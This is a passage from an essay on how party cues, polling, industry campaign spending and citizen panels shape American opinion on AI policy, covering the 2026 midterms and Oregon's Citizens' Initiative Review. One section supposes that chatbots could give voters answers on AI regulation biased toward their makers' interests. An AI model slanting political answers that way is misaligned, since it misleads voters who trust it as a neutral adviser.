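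The August survey's researchers think opposition to data centres helped Democrats win the midterms. People who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 per cent, and some of this preference remained after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. But voters in *Follow the Leader?* mostly picked a candidate first and adopted his policy later, so some opponents of data centres may have turned against them because the candidate they liked had.

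**Jobs and occupations.** In the Annenberg survey, 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. This might be because Democrats hold jobs that are more exposed to AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) tested a similar explanation for party differences in AI use, with data from a Gallup panel of workers. It found that 30.1 per cent of Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25 per cent of Republicans. Education accounted for most of that difference, and among people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were more likely to be frequent users.

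Fear of losing a job to AI was harder to explain this way. Bloom and Makridis found no significant difference between the parties through 2025, then a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. The jobs that Democrats and Republicans hold don't change much in a few months, so the mix of jobs alone can't have produced the gap. AI may have started to threaten the kinds of work Democrats do, or Democrats may have heard more warnings about it. Either way, the gap opened too late to explain why Democrats were already more concerned about AI in mid-2025.

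In the Axios Harris ratings of company reputations, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

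Democrats may therefore be judging AI companies partly by how close they seem to Trump. If so, dislike of executives is a way of following cues rather than an alternative to it, because the executives have become cues. But the evidence is thin. Anthropic was first rated in 2026, so we don't know what its gap would have been in 2024, and X's owner gave people many reasons unrelated to AI to take sides.

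Republicans can resent the AI industry too. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that 44 per cent of voters agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite. Voters agreed least with a statement by the technology investor Marc Andreessen.

### Party differences in other countries

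*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared German and American views on whether AI output should be moderated, for example to make it safer or less biased. Green Party supporters wanted moderation more than other Germans did, and Democrats wanted it more than other Americans did. The paper interprets these results as a sign of party elites' influence. But people may want moderation for the same reasons that they vote Green, without having heard the party's position on AI.

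*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which people's beliefs about who would gain and lose from AI tended to match their politics. Trump is unlikely to be the only reason for such differences, since he doesn't lead Germany or Canada. Neither survey followed opinion over time, so they can't show whether disagreement between the parties' supporters in those countries is growing.

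### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly told some Americans where their party or its leader stands on AI policy and compared their opinions with those of people who were not told, though some studies come close.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a politician's statement that AI and automation would create jobs, others that they would destroy jobs, and others that they might do either. A control group read no statement. The researchers used a fictitious politician to avoid any resemblance to a real leader.

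In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly influenced people who had initially held the opposite view, and Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by political ideology. About two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. These results suggest that people on the left and right respond to arguments about AI in similar ways when they don't know whose side the speaker is on, but they don't show how people respond when they do know.

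Pollsters sometimes mention a politician without testing whether the name changes people's answers. In a December 2025 poll, Demand Progress (2025), a campaign group, told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, and 70 per cent wanted their leaders to oppose it. Every Democrat who answered that question had heard Trump's name, so there was no comparison group. A randomized study registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026) asks some people to think about their economic identity before they answer questions about AI, but it does not vary what they hear from their party.

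The trends therefore can't prove that party leaders changed anyone's opinion of AI, or even that anyone's opinion changed. Suppose 59 of 100 Republicans are concerned about AI, as in 2023. If 20 of those 59 stop calling themselves Republicans, 39 of the remaining 80 are concerned. That is 49 per cent, the same as in 2026, even though nobody has changed their mind. A party is unlikely to lose a fifth of its supporters unnoticed in three years, but smaller losses could account for part of the fall. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check this by following the same people over time, as Slothuus and Bisgaard did in Denmark.

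The Republican split over state AI laws would make a good experiment because researchers could use real endorsements. They could tell one random group of Republicans that Trump wants to block these laws, tell another that DeSantis opposes blocking them, and tell a third nothing. If the first group moved towards Trump's position, many of the Republicans who seemed to defy him in 2025 probably hadn't heard where he stood. If it didn't move, Trump can't easily change their opinions about AI.

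## How easily can opinion on AI be steered?

When voters follow different cues, they make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in a large electorate. Mistakes don't cancel out when voters follow the same wrong cue, because they all make the same one. Simple arithmetic shows how many people a misleading cue must reach to change the result.

Suppose a question has one right answer, and each voter, deciding independently, has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. The majority of 11 such voters will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 per cent. With 1,001 voters, the chance that the majority is wrong is below one in a billion, even though about 400 of them will choose the wrong answer. The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind these figures in 1785.

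Now let a share c of a large electorate follow a single wrong cue, while everyone else still decides alone. The majority stays right only if

(1 − c) × 0.6 > 0.5,

so c must be below one sixth, or about 17 per cent. Someone who gets slightly more than a sixth of voters to follow a wrong cue can defeat an electorate that would otherwise be almost certain to get the answer right.

Rival cues can offset each other, as the table shows. The voters who decide for themselves still have a 60 per cent chance of being right.

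| Follow the wrong cue | Follow the right cue | Decide for themselves | Choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 48% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 54% |
| 35% | 25% | 40% | 49% |

It takes three new followers of the right cue to make up for two new followers of the wrong one. A voter who follows neither cue has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right answer, so on average the right answer loses 0.6 of a vote when she starts following the wrong cue and gains only 0.4 when she starts following the right one.

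These results depend on strong assumptions: there are only two options, everyone votes, followers always obey their cue, and the other voters make mistakes independently. Real voters read the same news, so their mistakes overlap even when they follow nobody. The 60 per cent figure is also invented. If it were 40 per cent, a large electorate of independent voters would almost certainly be wrong, and a good cue could lead it to the right answer. The arithmetic also fits questions of fact better than a vote on banning superintelligence, where the right choice depends on how much risk each voter would accept.

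Even a good cue can make an electorate less reliable. If every voter follows an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, each voter's chance of being right rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but the majority's chance falls from near certainty to 90 per cent. The electorate would do better if most voters didn't follow him, even though each has a good reason to.

### Do arguments about risk change people's minds?

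A sixth of the electorate is harder to move if people hold their opinions firmly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll in which Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power. Each person then saw one argument for worrying and gave a second estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

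In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. So the same kind of argument seemed to make people less worried when they could also read the objections. But the researchers compared separate rounds of a small poll, not randomly assigned groups. They also gave no replies to the objections, and someone who reads an argument followed by an unanswered objection may reasonably conclude that the objection succeeds.

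Some of the movement was probably noise. One of the eleven arguments, a dummy, claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. People also gave substantially lower estimates when the question had them choose a range by pressing a button.

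The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Its example of the chance that experts give to extinction was 5 per cent, but half the participants had started at 11 per cent or higher. A reader of the post suggested that people moved towards the experts' figure. If so, they were following the cue correctly, and a campaigner who quoted the figure to alarm them would have reassured them instead. With only about 45 people per argument, though, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

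A longer event produced a larger change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. In this group, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

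People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. Newcomers and experts had given similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew less tended to give higher ones. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Nobody can say whether their new estimates were more accurate, but an hour with one advocate is little reason to feel surer about a question that divides leading researchers.

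The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll in 2023. Only about half of them answered both surveys, there was no comparison group, and some may have felt they ought to look persuaded. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. An opponent on stage, as in the 2023 Toronto debate, may limit an advocate's influence more than a moderator who raises objections politely.

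### What happens when a poll mentions China?

Pollsters can get very different answers by changing what people would have to give up, without making any argument. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) reports that CNBC found 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent wanted them to continue. As reported, neither question mentioned China.

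Poll results vary when pollsters mention competition with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Voters gave a similar answer in March 2025, when most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

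The questions differ in more than whether they mention China. A voter can support stricter rules and still hope that American companies keep up, whereas slowing down more directly helps China gain on the US. None of these polls randomly assigned some people to a version that mentioned China and others to one that didn't, so we can't tell from them how much the mention changes people's answers. But they do show that a campaigner on either side could commission a truthful poll that seemed to support her position.

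Poll results on extinction also depend on the question asked. Politico found that 63 per cent thought it was a real possibility, while 33 per cent told the ABC/Post poll there was a high risk of it, according to The Pulse of NH. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second. An activist could tell the public that nearly two-thirds of Americans fear that AI might destroy humanity, and a lobbyist could reply that two-thirds do not see a high risk. Both would give people a cue about what their fellow citizens think.

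A survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, caused an open dispute over this kind of choice. In March 2026, the firm asked people which of two goals the government should put first. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The other was to encourage companies to innovate so that America stays ahead of the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Helping workers won by 58 to 20 per cent.

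In *Polling as Propaganda*, the technology policy think tank ITIF called this a false choice. It argued that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies, when technology that raises productivity has generally raised living standards. This is a good objection because someone who expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys would have had to choose "not sure".

Blue Rose's slides weaken two of ITIF's other complaints. ITIF accused the firm of influencing people's answers with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite". But according to the slides, Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in December 2025 and about workers in a separate survey three months later. ITIF also said that the firm had buried its most balanced result, that 44 per cent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 per cent pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the one ITIF thought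 too prominent, that 69 per cent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful.

On the same slide, when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, only 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent were pessimistic. The published answers to that question add up to 86 per cent, so it probably offered a middle option that the other question lacked. Even so, the share of optimists was 26 points lower than on the other question, which suggests that many people had no settled opinion to report.

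According to the survey's last slide, Blue Rose had tested more than 1,000 videos in survey experiments and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script claims that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says that no mainstream research supports a figure close to that. A script can win votes even if its forecast is unsound, and a campaign that tests only how much each video helps its candidate has no reason to notice the problem.

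### What the AI industry spent in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 congressional campaign. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network's Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not be spent on elections, though such gifts may free other donors' money for campaigning.

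After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Totals from federal records are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger figures probably include state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's next governor.

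Voters would often not have known that the advertisements they saw had anything to do with AI. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that in the state's Democratic primaries, groups funded by the two industries only occasionally alluded to those industries and mostly promised to fight Trump. Gold reports that in a Republican primary in Texas, Leading the Future called its candidate a "Trump conservative" in an advertisement that talked about investing in American technology to beat China but did not mention AI directly.

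The industry was therefore paying for opposite party cues in different states. A Democrat in Illinois could learn that one candidate opposed Trump, and a Republican in Texas could learn that another supported him. Both statements could be true, but neither voter learned why an AI investor wanted that candidate in Congress. The groups' names didn't help voters work this out. Leading the Future worked through Think Big and American Mission, while groups on the other side included Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. Broockman and his colleagues found that many people guess that an unfamiliar group shares their views, and such people could have supported any of these groups.

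### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan and lost to Micah Lasher by 39 to 35 per cent. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him.

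Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers, according to UA.News. A voter who disliked technology companies could have turned against Bores because of a message that technology investors had paid for. She would have followed the cue without changing her mind about AI, and perhaps against her own wishes about how to regulate it.

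The attacks may have helped Bores once people learned who was behind them. He was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future made him its first target, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, describes the attention as a boost to his campaign. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent in November 2025 to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and lost by four. Drivers in California had similarly used the insurance industry's position in 1988 as a sign of what to vote against.

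But we can't separate that effect from the others in this race. AI groups also put more than twice as much money into supporting Bores as into opposing him, and he might have come even closer to winning without the attacks. The retiring congressman and the governor supported Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help him.

A vote for Lasher was not a vote against regulating AI either. He supported a national pause on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". So although Leading the Future had defeated the politician it disliked, it had not necessarily defeated his policies.

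### Why win rates don't measure persuasion

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won (85 per cent), with two races still uncalled, as did 10 of the 17 that Public First backed (59 per cent). These win rates are almost no evidence of whether Leading the Future was better at persuading voters.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A hypothetical group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and 8 who have an even chance, should expect 42 winners even if its advertisements have no effect. On the same assumption, a second group that backs 5 safe candidates and 12 in even contests should expect about 11. These hypothetical records are almost the same as those of the real groups.

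A national swing can also make a group look effective or useless. Democrats did very well in 2026, and Stan cites a tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so some voters heard a different cue about AI from the one her backers had paid for, but nobody knows how many votes either message changed.

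Groups may also give money to likely winners to gain access to them, rather than to help them win. That doesn't always work either. Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting him, came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought it could do more there to build name recognition and shape candidates' approaches to AI policy. If that is its aim, a better measure of its success would be how its winners vote in Congress.

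Money can influence the cues voters receive without reaching the voters. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, who said the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of speaking up about AI safety. If a legislator stays silent because she has seen what happened to Bores, her supporters lose a cue without knowing it. A count of wins wouldn't include this effect, and it is difficult to tell whether it happened because there is no record of what politicians decided not to say. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies, so the threat evidently didn't frighten everyone.

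Campaigners could measure persuasion directly by sending an advertisement to randomly chosen households, then interviewing both those households and others that did not receive it. They would need to ask about AI policy as well as the candidate, since an advertisement can win votes by praising a politician's loyalty to Trump without changing opinions about AI.

### What the exit polls add

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. Leading the Future's spending clearly had not made AI popular, but the group had seldom used its advertisements to try. The advertisements therefore don't show whether an expensive campaign about the benefits of AI could improve its reputation.

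The industry itself seems to have doubted the value of the spending. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public distrust may be one reason. Blue Rose Research found that only 26 per cent of Americans trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, while 67 per cent distrusted them. With an audience that suspicious, industry money may be more effective when spent on messages about other subjects.

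The 56 per cent figure probably overstates how many votes AI decided. People often misjudge what influenced them, as Cohen's students did when they said they had judged welfare policies on the details. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Their party supported the industry, so a politician could easily misread their votes as approval of AI.

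### What if persuasion becomes cheap?

The networks needed tens of millions of dollars to send fairly crude messages. AI systems can write and test new ones at almost no cost. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what leaders would do if AI made public opinion cheaper to change. In each period, a leader wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances that may change later. She can enact it only if at least half the public supports it. She can pay to shift opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 10.

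Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving opinion costs her the square of the number of points she moves it, and that getting her way is worth 400. If she does not have to think about the future, she will move opinion by up to 20 points, since 20 squared is 400. She could then win a majority for a policy that 30 per cent of people support, but not for one that 25 per cent support. If AI cut her costs by three-quarters, she would move opinion by up to 40 points, which could win a majority for a policy with only 10 per cent support.

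She may also want to make her own policy less popular now, because she might want the opposite later and opinion would then be cheaper to reverse. Say that 70 per cent of people support the policy she wants now, but there is an even chance that she will want the opposite next year. If she does nothing now, reversing opinion would cost her 400, so she expects to pay 200. If she instead spends 100 now to bring support down to 60 per cent, a reversal would cost another 100. That adds 50 on average, for an expected total of 150.

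Kunievsky proves that with a single leader, any change in opinion that is worthwhile for the leader moves the public towards an even split or leaves it as far from one as before, because a divided public can be pushed either way at little cost. He calls this a pull towards polarization, by which he means an even split in opinion, whether or not it follows party lines. As persuasion becomes cheaper, opinion reaches an even split sooner. Similarly, a small group following a shared cue decides the outcome only when everyone else is almost evenly divided.

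This becomes more complicated when two leaders with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is also easy for the next leader to win back, so each has a reason to push opinion far enough in her own direction that her opponent would find it hard to reverse. Easier persuasion could therefore make the public either more divided or more united, depending on where opinion starts and how hard it is to move.

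Kunievsky assumes that spending changes opinion and models what leaders would do with that power. The midterms are a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for advertisements. The model leaves the leader's motives open, so it describes both a government that patiently builds support for a good policy and one that wants to enrich its friends.

### Asking a chatbot how to govern AI

Someone who does not want to read a bill or trust a politician can ask a chatbot instead. But if many voters ask the same model the same question, any bias in its answers becomes a shared cue, even though each voter sees only her own conversation. The effect on a vote would depend on how many people asked and how many accepted the answer. If 40 per cent of voters asked one chatbot about a ballot measure and 40 per cent of those accepted its answer, it would decide 16 per cent of the votes, just below the one-sixth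 limit for a single wrong cue.

Text written by AI can change opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of the policies before and after reading the message about it. Support rose by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

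The researchers told some people that the message was written by an expert AI model, told others that it was written by a human policy expert, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but they made no significant difference. The message moved people about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Older people were a partial exception and responded less well to the AI label.

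Both results call for caution. Every participant read a message, so part of the 9.74 points may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The team also deliberately picked subjects on which few people have firm views. But many AI policy questions are just as unfamiliar to most voters as payments to college athletes, so opinions on them may be about as easy to move. The researchers corrected the factual errors in the text, and participants read a fixed message instead of talking with a chatbot. The models available in 2026 are also far more capable than GPT-4o.

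The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and members of Congress have proposed similar rules. The experiment suggests that such labels won't protect people much from persuasion. But its labels only identified the writer as a human expert or an expert AI. In the model from *The Democratic Dilemma*, a listener most needs to know whether the adviser's interests match her own. The experiment did not test a label with that information, such as "the company that built this AI would profit from the policy."

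That information matters most when the question is about AI itself. A voter who asks a chatbot whether to ban superintelligence is consulting a product whose maker may be trying to build it. The company decides how to train the model and can change how it answers political questions. Those answers could be biased even if no employee intends to mislead anyone, because people who chose to work there may share the same outlook.

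Outsiders can at least test a chatbot in ways no human adviser would tolerate. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one word, pretend to be a worried parent or an investor, and publish the results. They could check whether it describes a bill less favourably when the bill would restrict the chatbot's maker. But the company may replace the model a few months later, and the old results would not show how the new one answers.

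Comparing chatbots from rival companies would help with some questions. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing networks in the midterms, which disagreed about whether states should write their own AI laws. If the two companies' chatbots gave the same account of that dispute, a voter would have some reason to trust it. Agreement about a ban on superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a ban would threaten both businesses. The models have also probably learned from much of the same text, so they could repeat the same mistake even if neither company wanted them to.

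A chatbot might surprise the voter by recommending strict rules for its own maker. By Calvert's reasoning, this would be strong evidence for the rules if the company would normally prevent such an answer, but the company may also profit from a chatbot that seems candid. Asking the chatbot who funds Think Big is safer, because the voter can check its answer against the group's federal filings.

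## Can more reliable cues be built?

A chatbot can explain a bill to a voter, but she can't tell whether its maker shares her interests. According to *The Democratic Dilemma*, she needs an adviser who is knowledgeable and shares her interests, or one kept honest by something like verification. Few of the people who now advise the public on AI meet those conditions. Some reformers have tried to create advisers who do.

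### Twenty-four voters and one page

Oregon has done this for ballot measures with a minipublic, a small group of citizens, chosen roughly at random, who study an issue and report a judgment. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) describes the state's Citizens' Initiative Review. Organisers draw 19 to 24 registered voters at random, with adjustments to make the panel resemble the electorate. The panel spends four or five days on a single measure, questioning campaigners from both sides and sometimes neutral experts, then writes one page with its main findings and the best arguments for and against. The state prints that page in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

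The members start out knowing little, but they learn during the week. They are likely to share other voters' interests because they are ordinary voters themselves. The process also provides some verification, because campaigners on each side have a strong incentive to point out the other side's false claims.

A panel comes close to measuring what the emulation standard requires. Larry Bartels had to simulate how Americans would have voted if they had known more, whereas Oregon informs a few voters and asks them. The panel's conclusion can be very different from the election result. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) describes the 2010 panel on Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail terms for repeat drunk drivers. About 70 per cent of voters supported the measure that September.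 The panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3 after hearing about consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered, but it passed with 57 per cent of the vote.

If well-informed Oregonians were evenly divided, a random group of 24 would split 21 to 3, or more unevenly, only about once in 3,600 tries. This figure overstates the evidence, because the members talked for five days and may have persuaded one another. Close votes are much weaker evidence. In 2014, an Oregon panel voted 11 to 9 against labels on genetically modified food, while a Colorado panel voted 11 to 9 for a similar measure. Even if 60 per cent of informed voters favour a measure, a majority of a random panel of 20 would support it only about 76 per cent of the time.

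### What readers of the statements learned

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards also tested whether the statements helped other voters. For four of the five measures they studied in 2014, they randomly chose who would read a statement, then asked true-or-false questions about the measure. In Phoenix, people decided for themselves whether to read the statement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

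| Measure | Did not read the statement | Read it |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon: a new system of primary elections | 36% | 44% |
| Oregon: labels on genetically modified food | 39% | 56% |
| Jackson County, Oregon: genetically modified crops | 50% | 65% |
| Colorado: labels on genetically modified food | 36% | 50% |
| Phoenix, Arizona: pensions | 34% | 44% |

The researchers estimated that reading a statement raised scores by about 13 points, after allowing for differences in age, education and interest in politics. The gap between people with the least and the most education was about 9 points. But on most measures, readers still got around half the answers wrong or said they didn't know. They also answered soon after reading, and in Jackson County people could have looked up the answers because the statement came on paper with a postal survey.

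Some readers also changed their votes. In the Jackson County experiment, 75 per cent of readers supported the measure, compared with 63 per cent of the control group. Reading the statement on Measure 73 doubled the number of people who at least leaned against it.

Readers seem to have used the panels' statements more as information than as endorsements, which was sensible given how evenly the panels were divided. Gastil and Knobloch (2021), in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, found that people who read the 2010 statement on medical marijuana were less likely to support the measure, although the panel had backed it by 13 to 11. Colorado's panel backed food labels, yet people who spent at least 30 seconds on its statement became less likely to support the labels.

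### How many voters noticed?

Among likely voters in Oregon, 40 per cent had heard of the review in 2010, 52 per cent in 2012 and 54 per cent in 2014. Only 20 per cent were "very aware" of it in 2014. Of those who had already voted when interviewers called that year, 44 per cent said they had read at least one statement.

These figures are probably too high. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a set of slides about the programme, puts the response rate at 9 per cent in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2012, and people who agree to a telephone interview about ballot measures are likely to be unusually interested in them. In Jackson County, 18 per cent had read the statement before they were surveyed. If the statement moved those readers by the 12 points found in the experiment, it changed the total by about 2 points. A shift of that size could have decided Oregon's 2014 vote on food labels, which failed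 with 50.5 per cent against, but it could not have stopped Measure 73.

A company can't bribe panel members before organisers have drawn their names, but it could try to influence the people who run the panels. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes the body that runs Oregon's panels as a state agency with 11 appointed members. The commission depends on gifts, grants and donations. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* requires it to decide before each general election whether it has enough money to do its work. Voters do not seem to mind the private funding. Among those with an opinion in 2014, 70 per cent preferred private money for one or two reviews per election to state money for reviewing every measure.

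Opponents can also try to get rid of the panels. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the commission. In 2026, no citizens' initiative reached the state's ballot, for the first time since 1966 (News From The States, 2026), so a panel had nothing to review.

### Citizen panels on AI

A few minipublics have discussed AI. In November 2023, the British group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public for a People's Panel on AI, which followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit and made recommendations. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians met to say what they wanted from AI, as part of their country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Meta worked with Stanford University on a larger one in 2023, in which about 1,500 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta, which makes chatbots, had a stake in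 which questions people discussed.

None of these groups had to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. A panel that did would have a harder task than the one that studied Measure 73. Its members could read a bill and notice what it failed to cover, as the Oregonians did. But they would also hear from experts who disagree as much as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and four days of questions would not settle a dispute those two have had for years. The panel could give better guidance on how much risk ordinary people would accept after thinking about it, since that depends on people's own values.

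### Voter guides and endorsement lists

A voter guide mostly gives people knowledge about the candidates or measures. An endorsement list shows people how a group would vote, which helps if they know that the group shares their interests. Cheryl Boudreau, Christopher Elmendorf and Scott MacKenzie have studied both in experiments during real elections in California. In *Roadmaps to Representation* (2019), they tested a guide with a kind of map that showed voters their own political position and those of the candidates. They judged it by whether people then chose candidates closer to their own views, a version of the emulation standard, and found that such maps could help. For a voter who often disagrees with a party, a map like this can do more than the party's endorsement.

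A map like this would be hard to draw for AI. Micah Lasher beat Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law, but Lasher supported a national pause on building data centres. It isn't clear which of them should rank higher on a single scale from less regulation to more. Whoever drew the map would have to decide whether policies on data centres counted as AI regulation, and could change how a candidate looked without printing anything false.

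Even the order of the arguments affects how readers judge them. In Jackson County, Gastil and colleagues gave people the same statement with either the arguments in favour or the arguments against placed first. Of those who read the arguments against second, 63 per cent rated them as weak, while 61 per cent of those who read them first rated them as strong. Votes did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the damage was limited, but a guide's editor could exploit this effect without readers noticing.

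Colorado already sends voters an official guide called the Blue Book. In an experiment there, one group read the guide's text on food labels, another read that text and the panel's statement, and a control group read neither. Reading the statement raised knowledge about as much as reading the Blue Book did. In the control group, 50 per cent intended to vote for labels, compared with about 41 per cent in each of the other groups. By that comparison, the panel's statement had no additional effect on voting intentions. The researchers credited the statement with changing votes only after they reclassified anyone who had spent less than 30 seconds on a page as not having read it. The first comparison is safer because people who read carefully may differ from people who skim.

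Endorsement lists can also change votes. In 2008, a political committee posted its own ballot guide to most households in Oregon, and researchers ran a randomized field experiment covering about 18 per cent of the state's households. The campaign won votes both for and against measures by changing how people voted, rather than whether they voted. The result does not show whether the people it persuaded shared the committee's aims. Those who did may have voted better because of the guide, but any who mistook it for neutral advice may have voted worse. People are bad at guessing what groups stand for, so a list would be more useful if it said at the top who had paid for it and what they wanted.

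### A report by experts who disagree

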